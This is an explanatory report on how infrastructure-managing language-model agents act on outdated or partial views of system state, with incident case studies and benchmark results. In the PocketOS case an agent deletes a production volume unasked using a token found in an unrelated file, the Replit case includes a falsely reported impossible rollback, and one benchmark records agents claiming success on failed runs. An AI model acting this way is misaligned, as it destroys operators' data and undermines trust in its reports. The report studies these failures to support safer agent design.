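# How language-model agents that manage infrastructure act on outdated or incomplete views of system state

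## What does an infrastructure agent see, and why can that view be wrong?

An infrastructure agent is a language model that operates computer systems, for example by restarting services, changing cloud resources or repairing clusters. It calls tools, reads the results and chooses the next action, repeating this until the job is done or someone stops it. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and controls how much of their output the model reads. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Azure, AWS and Google Cloud now offer agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems.

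An infrastructure agent works from text that tools produce about a system. The system keeps changing afterward, so the text can become outdated, and it may also omit a fact the agent needs.

### Cloud resources, Kubernetes and Terraform

A cloud provider rents out virtual machines, disks, networks and databases. Each of these is a resource, an object with an identifier, some settings and a status. Customers access their resources through the provider's web interface for programs (its API), usually using a command-line tool, a programming library or a web portal. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares this API to the system calls of an operating system, because every task a customer can perform must end in calls to it. Providers mostly don't disclose what happens behind the API.

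Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a cluster of machines, called nodes. The programs run in units called pods. *Reasoning about modern datacenter infrastructures using partial histories* (Sun, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes how one database, etcd, stores the state of the whole cluster. API servers sit between etcd and the other components and keep copies of that state in memory. Many of the other components keep their own copies of what the API servers send them. Some of these components are controllers, programs that compare the current state with the desired state and correct the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* gives the example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to approach the temperature someone has set. With many controllers at work, a cluster may never reach a stable state, and Kubernetes is designed to tolerate this.

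HashiCorp's Terraform manages cloud resources from a configuration, in which the user describes the resources that should exist. The "plan" command reads the existing objects, compares them with the configuration and proposes changes. The "apply" command carries out those changes. As HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains, Terraform also needs a state file to record, for example, that the machine called "foo" in the configuration is the machine with the ID i-abcd1234 at the provider. The file also holds a cached copy of every resource's attributes.

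### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to save money by deleting unused disks. Cloud disks can remain after the machines that used them are deleted, and Microsoft's *Find and delete unattached Azure managed and unmanaged disks* warns that customers keep paying for these disks. The agent calls a tool that lists the disks. On Azure, each entry has a ManagedBy field containing the ID of the machine that uses the disk, and the field is empty if no machine does. The harness adds the list to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it produces output. The model picks a disk with an empty field, perhaps asks a person for approval, and calls the delete tool. The harness then adds the tool's reply to the context, and the next turn begins.

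The authoritative state is the actual condition of the disk at any moment, as the provider holds it. The list that the tool returned is an observation. If a colleague attaches the disk to a new machine while the agent waits for approval, the list becomes a stale observation, because it was true earlier but no longer matches the authoritative state. If nobody touches the disk but it holds the only copy of last year's payroll, every field in the list is correct, but the list is still a partial observation because it leaves out a fact on which the right action depends. The check-use gap is the time between reading the list and deleting the disk.

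Providers catch some of these errors. According to AWS's *DeleteVolume*, AWS deletes a disk (a "volume", in its terms) only if no machine has it attached, so it refuses the request when an agent wrongly believes that an attached disk is detached. No such rule protects the payroll. The check also doesn't help if a colleague attached the disk between the agent's reading and the deletion, wrote data to it and detached it again, since the attachment field is empty both times. Azure records when a disk's attachment last changed, which would reveal this, provided that the agent's tool returns the timestamp and the agent compares it with the time of its own reading. According to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume*, the data is gone after deletion unless the owner took a snapshot first or a retention rule moves the disk to a recycle bin.

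People had this problem before agents did. Microsoft publishes a clean-up script with instructions to run it once in listing mode, review the disks, and run it again in deleting mode. The second run makes a new list, but the reviewer approved only the earlier one, so the script also deletes any disk that was detached after the review.

### State, observation and belief

The partially observable Markov decision process is a standard model for acting on a system that one cannot see directly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) applies it to language-model agents. At each step, the system is in a true state s. The agent takes an action a, and the system moves to a new state s' with probability T(s' | s, a). The agent then receives an observation o, which shows only part of s', so it maintains an estimate of the state, called a belief b, and updates it after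 every step.

Lin and colleagues leave the update as an unspecified function. In the textbook version, b gives a probability to every possible state, and the update has two parts:

- predict: b⁻(s') = Σₛ T(s' | s, a) · b(s)
- correct: b⁺(s') ∝ P(o | s', a) · b⁻(s')

The first line, the prediction step, updates the old belief to account for changes that may have happened since. The second reweights the result by how likely the new observation would be in each state. In the disk example, the agent can be nearly certain right after the listing that no machine uses the disk. If there is a 1% chance each minute that somebody attaches it, then after ten minutes without a new reading, the prediction step alone lowers that belief to about 90% (0.99 to the tenth power).

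An agent's context has no prediction step, so the line with the empty ManagedBy field reads the same after ten minutes as after a night spent waiting for approval. Unless the harness adds timestamps, the model may have no way to tell which delay occurred. The context also stores observations rather than probabilities. If the tool fails to return a disk, the disk is missing from the context, whereas a belief would still assign some probability to its existence. If the agent lists the disks again, both lists stay in the context, and only their order shows that the first is superseded.

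A capable model could make up for much of this by reasoning about elapsed time and about what it has not seen. To do so, it would need some idea of how often other people and programs change the system, because T has to cover their actions as well as the agent's own. Tools rarely return that information.

### Where wrong views come from

Some observations are already out of date when the agent receives them, because they come from a copy of the state that lags behind the original. Sun and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable in large clusters, since giving every component the full and current state would take too many resources with thousands of nodes and tens of thousands of components. Each component therefore acts on a partial history, a subset of the changes that took place. Their main example is a known Kubernetes bug, number 59848. A pod runs on node 1, and an API server moves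 it to node 2 during an upgrade. A second API server has lost its connection to etcd and still lists the pod on node 1. Node 1 restarts, happens to read its pod assignments from the second server, and starts the pod again. Two pods with the same name now run at once, which violates a Kubernetes guarantee. Sun and colleagues call this pattern time travel, because node 1 received an older state than the one it had already acted on.

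How exposed an agent is to stale data depends on how its tools read. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, a read request with default settings returns the most recent data, while one with the parameter resourceVersion="0" may return data of any age, even older than what the same client has already seen. Kubernetes' *Consistent Reads from Cache* reports that, over almost a year of use, when a default read had to wait for the API server's cache to catch up with etcd, the cache was fresh enough within 110 milliseconds in 99.9% of cases. An agent that takes two minutes between reading and acting adds a delay roughly a thousand times as long. For an agent with well-built Kubernetes tools, then, most of the staleness probably arises after the read. An agent can't judge how current its copy of a listed object is from the object's version number, which only shows when the object last changed.

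AWS gives weaker guarantees for its virtual machines. *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that the effect of one command may not be visible to the next. An agent that creates a machine and immediately queries it can get a "NotFound" error although the machine exists. If the agent gets the same error after a command to terminate a machine, the machine could still be running and costing money. AWS advises customers to repeat the query, with waits that grow from a couple of seconds to a few minutes.

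Even an up-to-date read shows only the system's current state, not how it got there. Sun and colleagues describe a Kubernetes controller that should release a pod's storage when someone marks the pod for deletion. If the pod is both marked and deleted between two of the controller's reads, the controller never detects the mark and never releases the storage. This is one way the unused disks in the example can arise. An agent that joins an incident late can similarly miss earlier events. Clusters on the current generation of etcd keep their record of changes for five minutes by default, so the record of events that would explain the current state may already be gone.

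Terraform adds a written record that can differ from what is actually in the cloud. By default, it queries every resource before it makes a plan. This is slow on large systems because each resource takes hundreds of milliseconds and the number of requests is limited. HashiCorp acknowledges that larger users often turn this refresh off for that reason, and the cached attributes then serve as "the record of truth". HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. It also warns that an early preview can differ from the final effect if somebody changes the system in the meantime. The refresh covers only the resources in the state file. Li and colleagues stress this limit, noting that Terraform does not detect changes that come from other workflows.

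Losing the state file is worse than letting it go out of date. Terraform stores the file on the local disk by default, and HashiCorp's *State* lists its loss as a risk. Without the file, Terraform has no link between the configuration and the running machines, so it treats every declared resource as not yet created. At least one real incident with an agent began in much this way. A wrong setting can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In an exercise in HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, the user points Terraform at a different region. Terraform looks there for a machine that is running elsewhere, concludes that it has been destroyed, and proposes to remove it from the state file.

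Metrics lag behind the system because a figure for processor load or error rate is usually an average over a period that has already ended, and the monitoring system needs more time to collect and publish it. An agent that restarts a service and checks the error rate ten seconds later may be reading a figure from before the restart. Metrics are also the natural way to check whether a resource is still in use, and Terraform's state can't replace them. Yang and colleagues found that it captures which resources exist but gives no easy access to how they are running.

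The reply to a write can also mislead the agent. Suppose the agent requests a new disk and the provider creates it, but the reply arrives after the harness has stopped waiting. The agent sees "timeout", and if it treats this as a failure and tries again, it ends up with two disks. AWS's *Why does the new Amazon EBS volume I created* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which a creation command succeeds and returns an ID but the customer then cannot find the disk, because AWS registered the request before checking the encryption key. Other writes are slow to finish, and a disk may stay in the state "deleting" for several minutes. Even when the reply is a plain error message, the agent has to guess the cause. Li and colleagues list four possibilities: outdated context, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota, or a conflict with another operation still under way.

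Permissions can limit an agent's view in ways that are hard for the agent to notice. Kubernetes divides most resources into namespaces and controls access to each. A tool that lists only the agent's own namespace returns a list that looks complete, but doesn't show that a service in another namespace depends on one of the items. Wider permissions are not a simple fix. Li and colleagues want each agent session to have a limited view because an agent that sees the whole shared state could mistake unrelated resources and temporary failures for its own concern. In their design, a separate layer compensates for this deliberately partial view by keeping the global state and checking each operation against it.

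An agent may also see only part of a long output. The Kubernetes API can deliver a long list in pages, and an agent that stops after the first page has seen a fraction of the cluster. Later pages show the state as of the first request, so the full list is consistent but may be out of date by the time the agent finishes reading it. Harnesses also shorten long outputs, and the context window limits how much the model can take in at once. Yang and colleagues tested an agent that managed virtual machines through Terraform and could not pass the whole state file to its model. It succeeded in 33% of trials on update tasks, compared with 67% for the three agents that used other interfaces. They blame the missing state, and expected longer context windows to help. However, there were only three update tasks, and the model was a version of GPT-4 tuned for Azure, so the result is more useful as an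 illustration of the problem than as a prediction of how a current agent would perform.

An agent's view can also be wrong because it relies on information it read earlier. A list of disks from the third turn is still in the context at the fortieth, including disks that the agent deleted at the twentieth. Agents with persistent memory also carry outdated information between sessions. For example, a note that "the staging database is safe to reset" may remain in memory after it stops being true. Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems*, rank stale memory above the limited context window as a source of uncertainty in cloud operations, because a bigger window doesn't help an agent that fills it with outdated notes. This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and they did not measure it.

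### Neighbouring problems

Averaging more readings reduces random noise, such as response times that scatter around a true value. It doesn't correct a lagging cache, which returns the same wrong answer each time. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues use the usual terms, classing noise as aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variability, and outdated memory as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete or imperfect knowledge.

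Deception differs from staleness in its origin. An attacker may plant false text in a log or a support ticket to steer the agent, so the defence has to start with who can write what the agent reads. A stale observation was once true, and nobody wrote it to mislead the agent. Staleness also differs from hallucination, which Lin and colleagues describe as an error that often arises within the agent's own processing. An agent can reason correctly from a stale list and still delete the wrong disk. In practice the categories overlap. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues describe an invented result that one agent saves to shared memory and another later retrieves as if it were a record.

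### How quickly a view expires

The longer the check-use gap, the more likely the resource is to change before the agent acts. If changes arrive independently at a constant average rate r, the chance of at least one during a gap of length t is 1 − exp(−rt). With an average of one change every ten minutes, that chance is 18% for a two-minute gap and 95% for a thirty-minute gap.

Most changes are harmless. If someone edits a label on the disk, for example, deleting the disk is as safe as before. An invalidating change, such as attaching the disk to a machine, makes the planned action unsafe or wrong. If one change in ten is invalidating, r for these changes is 0.01 per minute, and the chance that at least one has occurred is 2% after two minutes and 26% after thirty. After half an hour, then, the resource has almost certainly changed, but the plan is still sound in about three cases out of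 four. A check at the moment of the write that blocks the action after any change would therefore stop many safe actions.

Batches are riskier than single actions because the rates add up. Suppose a reviewer takes a day to approve a list of fifty unused disks, and each disk goes back into use at an average rate of once every thirty days. The chance that any given disk has gone back into use by the time of approval is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the fifty has is 1 − exp(−50/30), or about 81%.

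The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate of change. Infrastructure changes come in bursts, when a team deploys a new version or when controllers and engineers respond to a failure. People are also most likely to use a repair agent during these bursts, so a rate taken from an average week will make the agent's view look safer than it is.

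## What has gone wrong when agents acted on a wrong view?

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On the night of 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The deletion included a database with two and a half years of homework and projects. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site, published a timestamped post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata, and later described the night in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

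The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS and wanted to add it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. Sharing the project would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he overruled it.

At about 10 p.m. he started the deployment from a new laptop. He believed the Terraform state file was in shared online storage, but it was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to build the whole platform again, with about a hundred new resources instead of the five or six he expected. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan when he noticed this. He cancelled it, but AWS had already created some of the duplicates.

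The course platform was still intact when Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the state file describing the duplicates with the old one describing the course platform. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletion with the command-line tool and would run "terraform destroy", since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it proceed. The command deletes everything the state file lists, and by about 11 p.m. the course platform's database, network and load balancers were gone.

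His two accounts differ on whether the agent had finished deleting duplicates when he handed over the archive. In the post-mortem, it was still deleting them. In the interview, he first says it had finished, then concedes that he had only assumed so. In both accounts, the swap of state files came before the destroy command, which explains the loss.

Short retellings of the incident tend to blur its cause. The missing file on the new laptop only led to duplicates, though Fortune (2026) puts the root cause in that setup mistake. Had the agent run the same command before unpacking the archive, it would have removed the duplicates and left the platform alone. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a destroy command run against a stale state file. The file was older than the one it replaced, but the platform it listed still existed, so Terraform could delete it. Grigorev's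 belief about the file's contents was outdated, and apparently the agent's was too. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so its context probably held a record of the change that made its plan unsafe. Grigorev quotes only a few lines of the session, too few to tell why the agent didn't connect that change to its plan.

Listing the contents of the state file after the swap would have exposed the error. Terraform normally prints what it is about to destroy and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev mentions an auto-approve command in his timeline, which skips the wait. Deletion protection on the database, or the separate Terraform project the agent had proposed, would have prevented the loss whatever he and the agent believed. Grigorev has since enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. The nightly backups were no help because the deletion request covered them too. AWS support found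 a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it about 24 hours later.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's production database on Friday 24 April with a single request. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the production data.

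The agent either didn't know or didn't consider what the volume contained. Railway's storage design makes that mistake easy. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and warns that deleting a volume permanently removes all its data. In a Railway forum thread, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a user recalls that one creation request used to produce an instance in every environment. A single volume ID could therefore cover both staging and production.

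It is unclear whether PocketOS's volume did so. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, refers only to "a production volume", which would also be consistent with the agent picking the wrong ID. Either way, the agent could probably have found out before it acted, because the API has queries for a project's volumes and for the details of each instance.

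The agent's wrong belief about the volume led to data loss only because three other conditions were also present. The customer and the provider describe those conditions differently.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token | He created it to manage web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. He calls every Railway token "effectively root". | It had account-wide access. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious. |
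| Confirmation | The API asked for none. | The API deleted at once, while the web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. |
| Backups | They were on the same volume and disappeared with it. | The deletion extended to the backups and made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. |

If the volume belonged to production alone, a token restricted to staging should have stopped the request. A 48-hour delay, which Railway has since added to the API, would have made the deletion reversible. Neither measure would have corrected the agent's belief that the volume was staging-only. The agent also deleted the volume without asking, which would have been a fault even if that belief had been correct.

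Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had since recovered the data and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

### What an agent's own explanation is worth

In the common version of the PocketOS story, the agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation comes from the agent itself. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this, a reply he presents as a confession.

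The agent's answer is weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes such an answer from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion, the rules against it and a demand for an explanation. It could have produced a fitting account even if it had made no such assumption before the deletion. Some of the answer can be checked. Crane confirms that the rules the agent cites match Cursor's published rules and his own, and a log of its tool calls would show whether it had looked up the volume. But the log couldn't confirm that the agent made the guess it describes, and it may never have considered production at all.

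Agents also get plain facts wrong after an accident. In July 2025, the software platform Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of the company SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, the agent then told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data.

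Rerunning the situation is a better test of a suspected cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Replit case offline as a repository whose tests use the production database, so running them wipes live data. The control was identical except that its tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all 108 replications, which covered 96 incidents of many kinds, five models repeated the original error in 18% to 33% of their sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. A single unnoticed fact about the environment is therefore enough to produce this kind of harm in current models. The replication cannot establish that it also caused the July 2025 incident, which would require Replit's logs.

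Wang and colleagues then added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. Harm fell for all five models, and fell to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that left out the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Rates that high suggest that the study selected replications in which the models nearly always fail, so the 2% is weak evidence about everyday use. Most of the harm also remained when the note gave the fact without its consequence. Giving an agent the missing fact may not be enough if the model doesn't work out what it means for its next action.

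### The same fault without a language model

On 19 October 2025, conventional automation at AWS caused a long outage by acting on an outdated check. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a component called the Planner regularly writes plans that list the addresses DynamoDB's name should return. Three independent copies of a second component, the Enactor, apply these plans. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

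That night the sequence went as follows:

1. One Enactor passed this check and began to apply its plan, but had to retry several updates and fell far behind.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. In AWS's words, its check "was stale by this time".
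4. The second Enactor, now cleaning up, deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. That plan was the active one, so DynamoDB's regional name no longer led to any address.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began, but the effects on other services lasted until the afternoon.

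Step 3 is a check-use gap because the Enactor's check was correct when it ran but was not repeated at the time of the write. The clean-up had a different flaw. It selected plans for deletion by age and apparently did not check whether they were in use. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race between them.

Later that morning, a second wrong view made the problem worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, began to use new machines before the machines' network settings had arrived, so health checks failed on healthy machines. The automation took these machines out of service, then put them back when the next check passed. Engineers ended this at 9:36 a.m. by disabling the automatic removal.

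The fault is older than language models, and even careful, experienced engineers built it into a critical system. They could trace it to a fixed rule and change that rule. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's decision can change from one run to the next, so the same conditions may lead to a different outcome.

### What incident reports leave open

It can be hard to decide whether a case belongs in this category. In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that one of several recent incidents on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer, not the tool, carried out the action, and Amazon calls it user error. The extent of AI involvement is also disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting first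 listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages.

A larger collection of cases also can't show how often agents fail in this way. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 public records of agent-related events. They warn against inferring failure rates from these records, because the catalogue has no count of the agents in use and no comparable systems without the fault. Of the 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 (95%) did real harm. Agents' mistakes surely cause harm less often than that, but people rarely publish the harmless ones. This matters particularly for stale views, since an agent that acts on an old list and happens to be right leaves nothing to report. The 18% to 33% that Wang and colleagues measured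 also doesn't show how often agents fail in real use, because they built their tests from failures that had already made the news.

Reports of these incidents need checking. Of the 253 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name, and another two conflicted with their sources. One of those two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. First-hand accounts are better but seldom neutral. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his, and Railway used its reply partly to promote its own products for agents. Even AWS's detailed summary did not explain why the outage took so long to resolve, as The Pragmatic Engineer noted.

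It is also unclear whether people would have done better. Grigorev thinks he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he knows what happens when someone unpacks a production state file and then runs a destroy command. That is plausible, but he also saw the command coming and let it run. In 2017, an authorised AWS employee who was following an established playbook mistyped one input and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. That mistake came from a typing error rather than an outdated view, so it doesn't settle the comparison. Settling it would require giving people and agents the same tasks on the same system, with the same changes happening partway through. The controls that Wang and colleagues built remove the hazard but still use the agent, so they don't answer this question either.

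## Do agents notice that what they have read is out of date?

An agent acting on an outdated view can notice the problem only if its context contains evidence of it. The agent that destroyed the DataTalks.Club platform probably had evidence that its plan was no longer safe, but an agent that deletes a disk a colleague attached a minute ago has none.

Whether an agent can notice a change depends on what its context contains when it acts:

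- Nothing reveals the change. A list of disks reads the same whether or not somebody has since attached one of them.
- A cue is present, such as a timestamp, a version number or a notice that a file was modified. It suggests that the observation may be out of date, usually without giving the current value.
- Later evidence contradicts the earlier reading, for example a newer list or an unexpected error.

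Staleness is detectable if the context contains a cue that the system has changed or evidence that contradicts the earlier reading, and undetectable otherwise. A model can be faulted for not noticing staleness only if it was detectable. If it was undetectable, the model may still have been wrong not to read the system again, but it had to make that decision without knowing whether anything had changed.

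### When nothing reveals the change

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop's code. The agent reads a configuration file that offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no, which would be correct under the only threshold it has seen.

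One benchmark measures the effect of outdated context with 40 tasks built from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that each require facts from several documents. Each task gives the agent a folder of documents in which one or more of the necessary facts, such as a date or a name, have been altered. As soon as the agent reads an altered sentence, the benchmark restores the original, so the agent's context no longer matches the file. An answer counts as right only if it agrees with the restored file.

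With unaltered files, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. With the swap and no warning, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro 24 and GLM 5.2 15, so the swap led to wrong answers on 40% to 63% of the questions. Liu and colleagues found that many of GLM's wrong answers repeated the outdated value, but they give no exact count.

These errors are weak evidence about the models' ability to notice a change, because the agents received no sign of one. The correct answers are also hard to interpret, because HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia and a model may have known some of the true facts from its training. An agent managing infrastructure can't rely on training to know whether a particular disk is in use.

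Agents also can't detect elapsed time without timestamps. Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, collected 1,864 conversations that end with a question an earlier tool result could answer. They made three versions of each, which differ only in how long the user waits before asking. Human annotators judged whether the assistant should call the tool again or answer directly. Without timestamps, the three versions look identical to the model, and the models agreed with the annotators about as often as random guessing would.

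A model can still read again without being prompted. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a browser in simulated office software. In every task, a value changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks where the location of a clinic session changed without notice. In all 10 tasks where the limit in an insurance policy changed without notice, the same model checked the policy again and approved the right amount.

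The most notable of several differences between the two tasks is that only the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval. Opus 5 may have checked again because this wording indicated that the date mattered. With the same insurance instructions, however, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 1 of 10 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none.

### When a cue is in view

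Liu and colleagues also tried adding a line to the next tool output to alert the agent that a named file had been modified. Correct answers rose to 26 of 40 for Sonnet 5, 31 for DeepSeek and 23 for GLM. GLM's runs show why the gain was modest. The agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it read a file again after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. In 14 of those 22 tasks, the alert came only when the agent was already trying to answer.

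A more forceful version gave the agent a tool that showed the old and new text side by side, and blocked its answer until it had looked at the comparison. This raised the scores to between 31 and 38, but the agent used 60% to 83% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than it did without help.

The proposed remedy, Concord, corrects outdated text in the agent's context. It records which file and lines each tool result came from. When a file changes, Concord finds the results that depend on the changed lines. It replaces the old text if the edit is small. Otherwise, it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions. They used 5% to 15% fewer tokens than without help, but 28% to 77% more than on unaltered files.

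The perfect score would be hard to reproduce in a cloud account. The prototype detects only changes made through the runtime's own editing tool, but a colleague, a controller or another program can also change a disk. Concord would need the provider to report such changes, or it would have to query the provider repeatedly and might miss quick ones. It also does not correct the agent's own summaries and plans. If the agent has already written "disk 7 is unused, delete it next", that line stays in the context after Concord has corrected the list.

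Labelling tool results with their age and version seems to help a little. In one test in *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 managed files in a simulated cloud-sharing service and received a very old result that no longer applied to its task. It acted wrongly in all ten trials when the labels were hidden and in six of ten when they were visible. If the labels made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Even if the effect is real, an agent that still fails in six of ten trials needs some other protection.

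Timestamps had a similarly limited effect in the conversations that Cheng and colleagues built. No model scored above 65% for agreement with human preferences, where guessing gives 50%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the score does not measure how much damage an agent would do.

The clearest case of agents ignoring a visible cue involves tool definitions. A tool's definition lists the arguments it accepts, and the agent receives this list with the request. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule a calendar event with the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field to "guests", and the new definition showed the change. If an agent still used the old name, the service accepted the call but ignored the unknown field and stored the event without participants.

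Across changes of this kind, agents that had done an earlier task succeeded 49% of the time. Agents without that experience succeeded in at least 88% of the tasks where the documentation was complete, so earlier success misled the experienced agents. Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. One reasoned that it could search again "but I already know the format from the previous search". In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported at the end that the task was done. Most of the six models were small, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger models.

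Opus 5 also did poorly when it was only reminded to check. It booked correctly in 2 of 16 tasks when the clinic's confirmation page included an instruction to verify the location and a link to the record, compared with 15 when the page also showed the current location. The reminder did not indicate that anything had changed, so it was a weaker cue than an alert about a modified file.

### When later evidence contradicts the reading

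*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measures how long agents keep using commands that have stopped working. Its tasks resemble system administration, such as finding a corrupted log file or listing scheduled jobs. The 28 commands have random names like fn_32e7, so an agent must learn what each one does by trying it. After each task, the benchmark reassigns the names of seven commands. A stale call is a call to a name that no longer does what the agent learned.

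| Model | Stale calls per task | With added memory | Five-task runs completed | With added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |

A model can't discover that a name has been reassigned without calling it, so the first mistaken call is not its fault. Repeated calls are harder to excuse, because the names of the output fields show which command ran. In one run, Qwen had learned that fn_fc40 searches files. After the reassignment, the command returned empty results. The agent guessed that the file might have a number in its name and kept calling fn_fc40 with slightly different search terms. Empty results are ambiguous in real operations too, as in the earlier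 case of Terraform looking for a machine in the wrong region.

An agent may make few stale calls only because it stops early. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost none, but it gave up too early to solve any tasks. The count for Gemini 3.5 Flash is more informative because that model finished nearly all its runs.

For the added memory, the agent kept and updated its own notes on what each command does and how to solve each kind of task. All four models completed more runs with these notes, but stale calls fell for only two. Stale calls rose for Sonnet 4.5. Toh and colleagues attribute this to notes that preserve outdated knowledge when the agent doesn't revise them well. Each condition had 20 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

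Memory creates the same problem in ordinary conversation. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without saying so. For example, a user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. Both remarks lie in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. The model then gets three kinds of question. The best of the nine models without a special memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall:

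| Kind of question | The same fact changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old information still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that it still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on it without mentioning it | 71% | 55% |

The broken leg belongs in the right-hand column because the model has to infer that an injury affects the commute. Most other models did far worse, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. Some scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who used to live in Portland mentions a bark scorpion and dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that he has moved, but an uncertain answer would not be obviously wrong.

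The gap between 92% and 30% matters most for operations. Gemini usually recognised outdated information when asked about it directly, but accepted it when the request assumed it was true. Engineers' requests often contain such assumptions. For example, "Staging is idle, so shrink its database" assumes that staging is still idle, but the engineer's information may be as old as the agent's.

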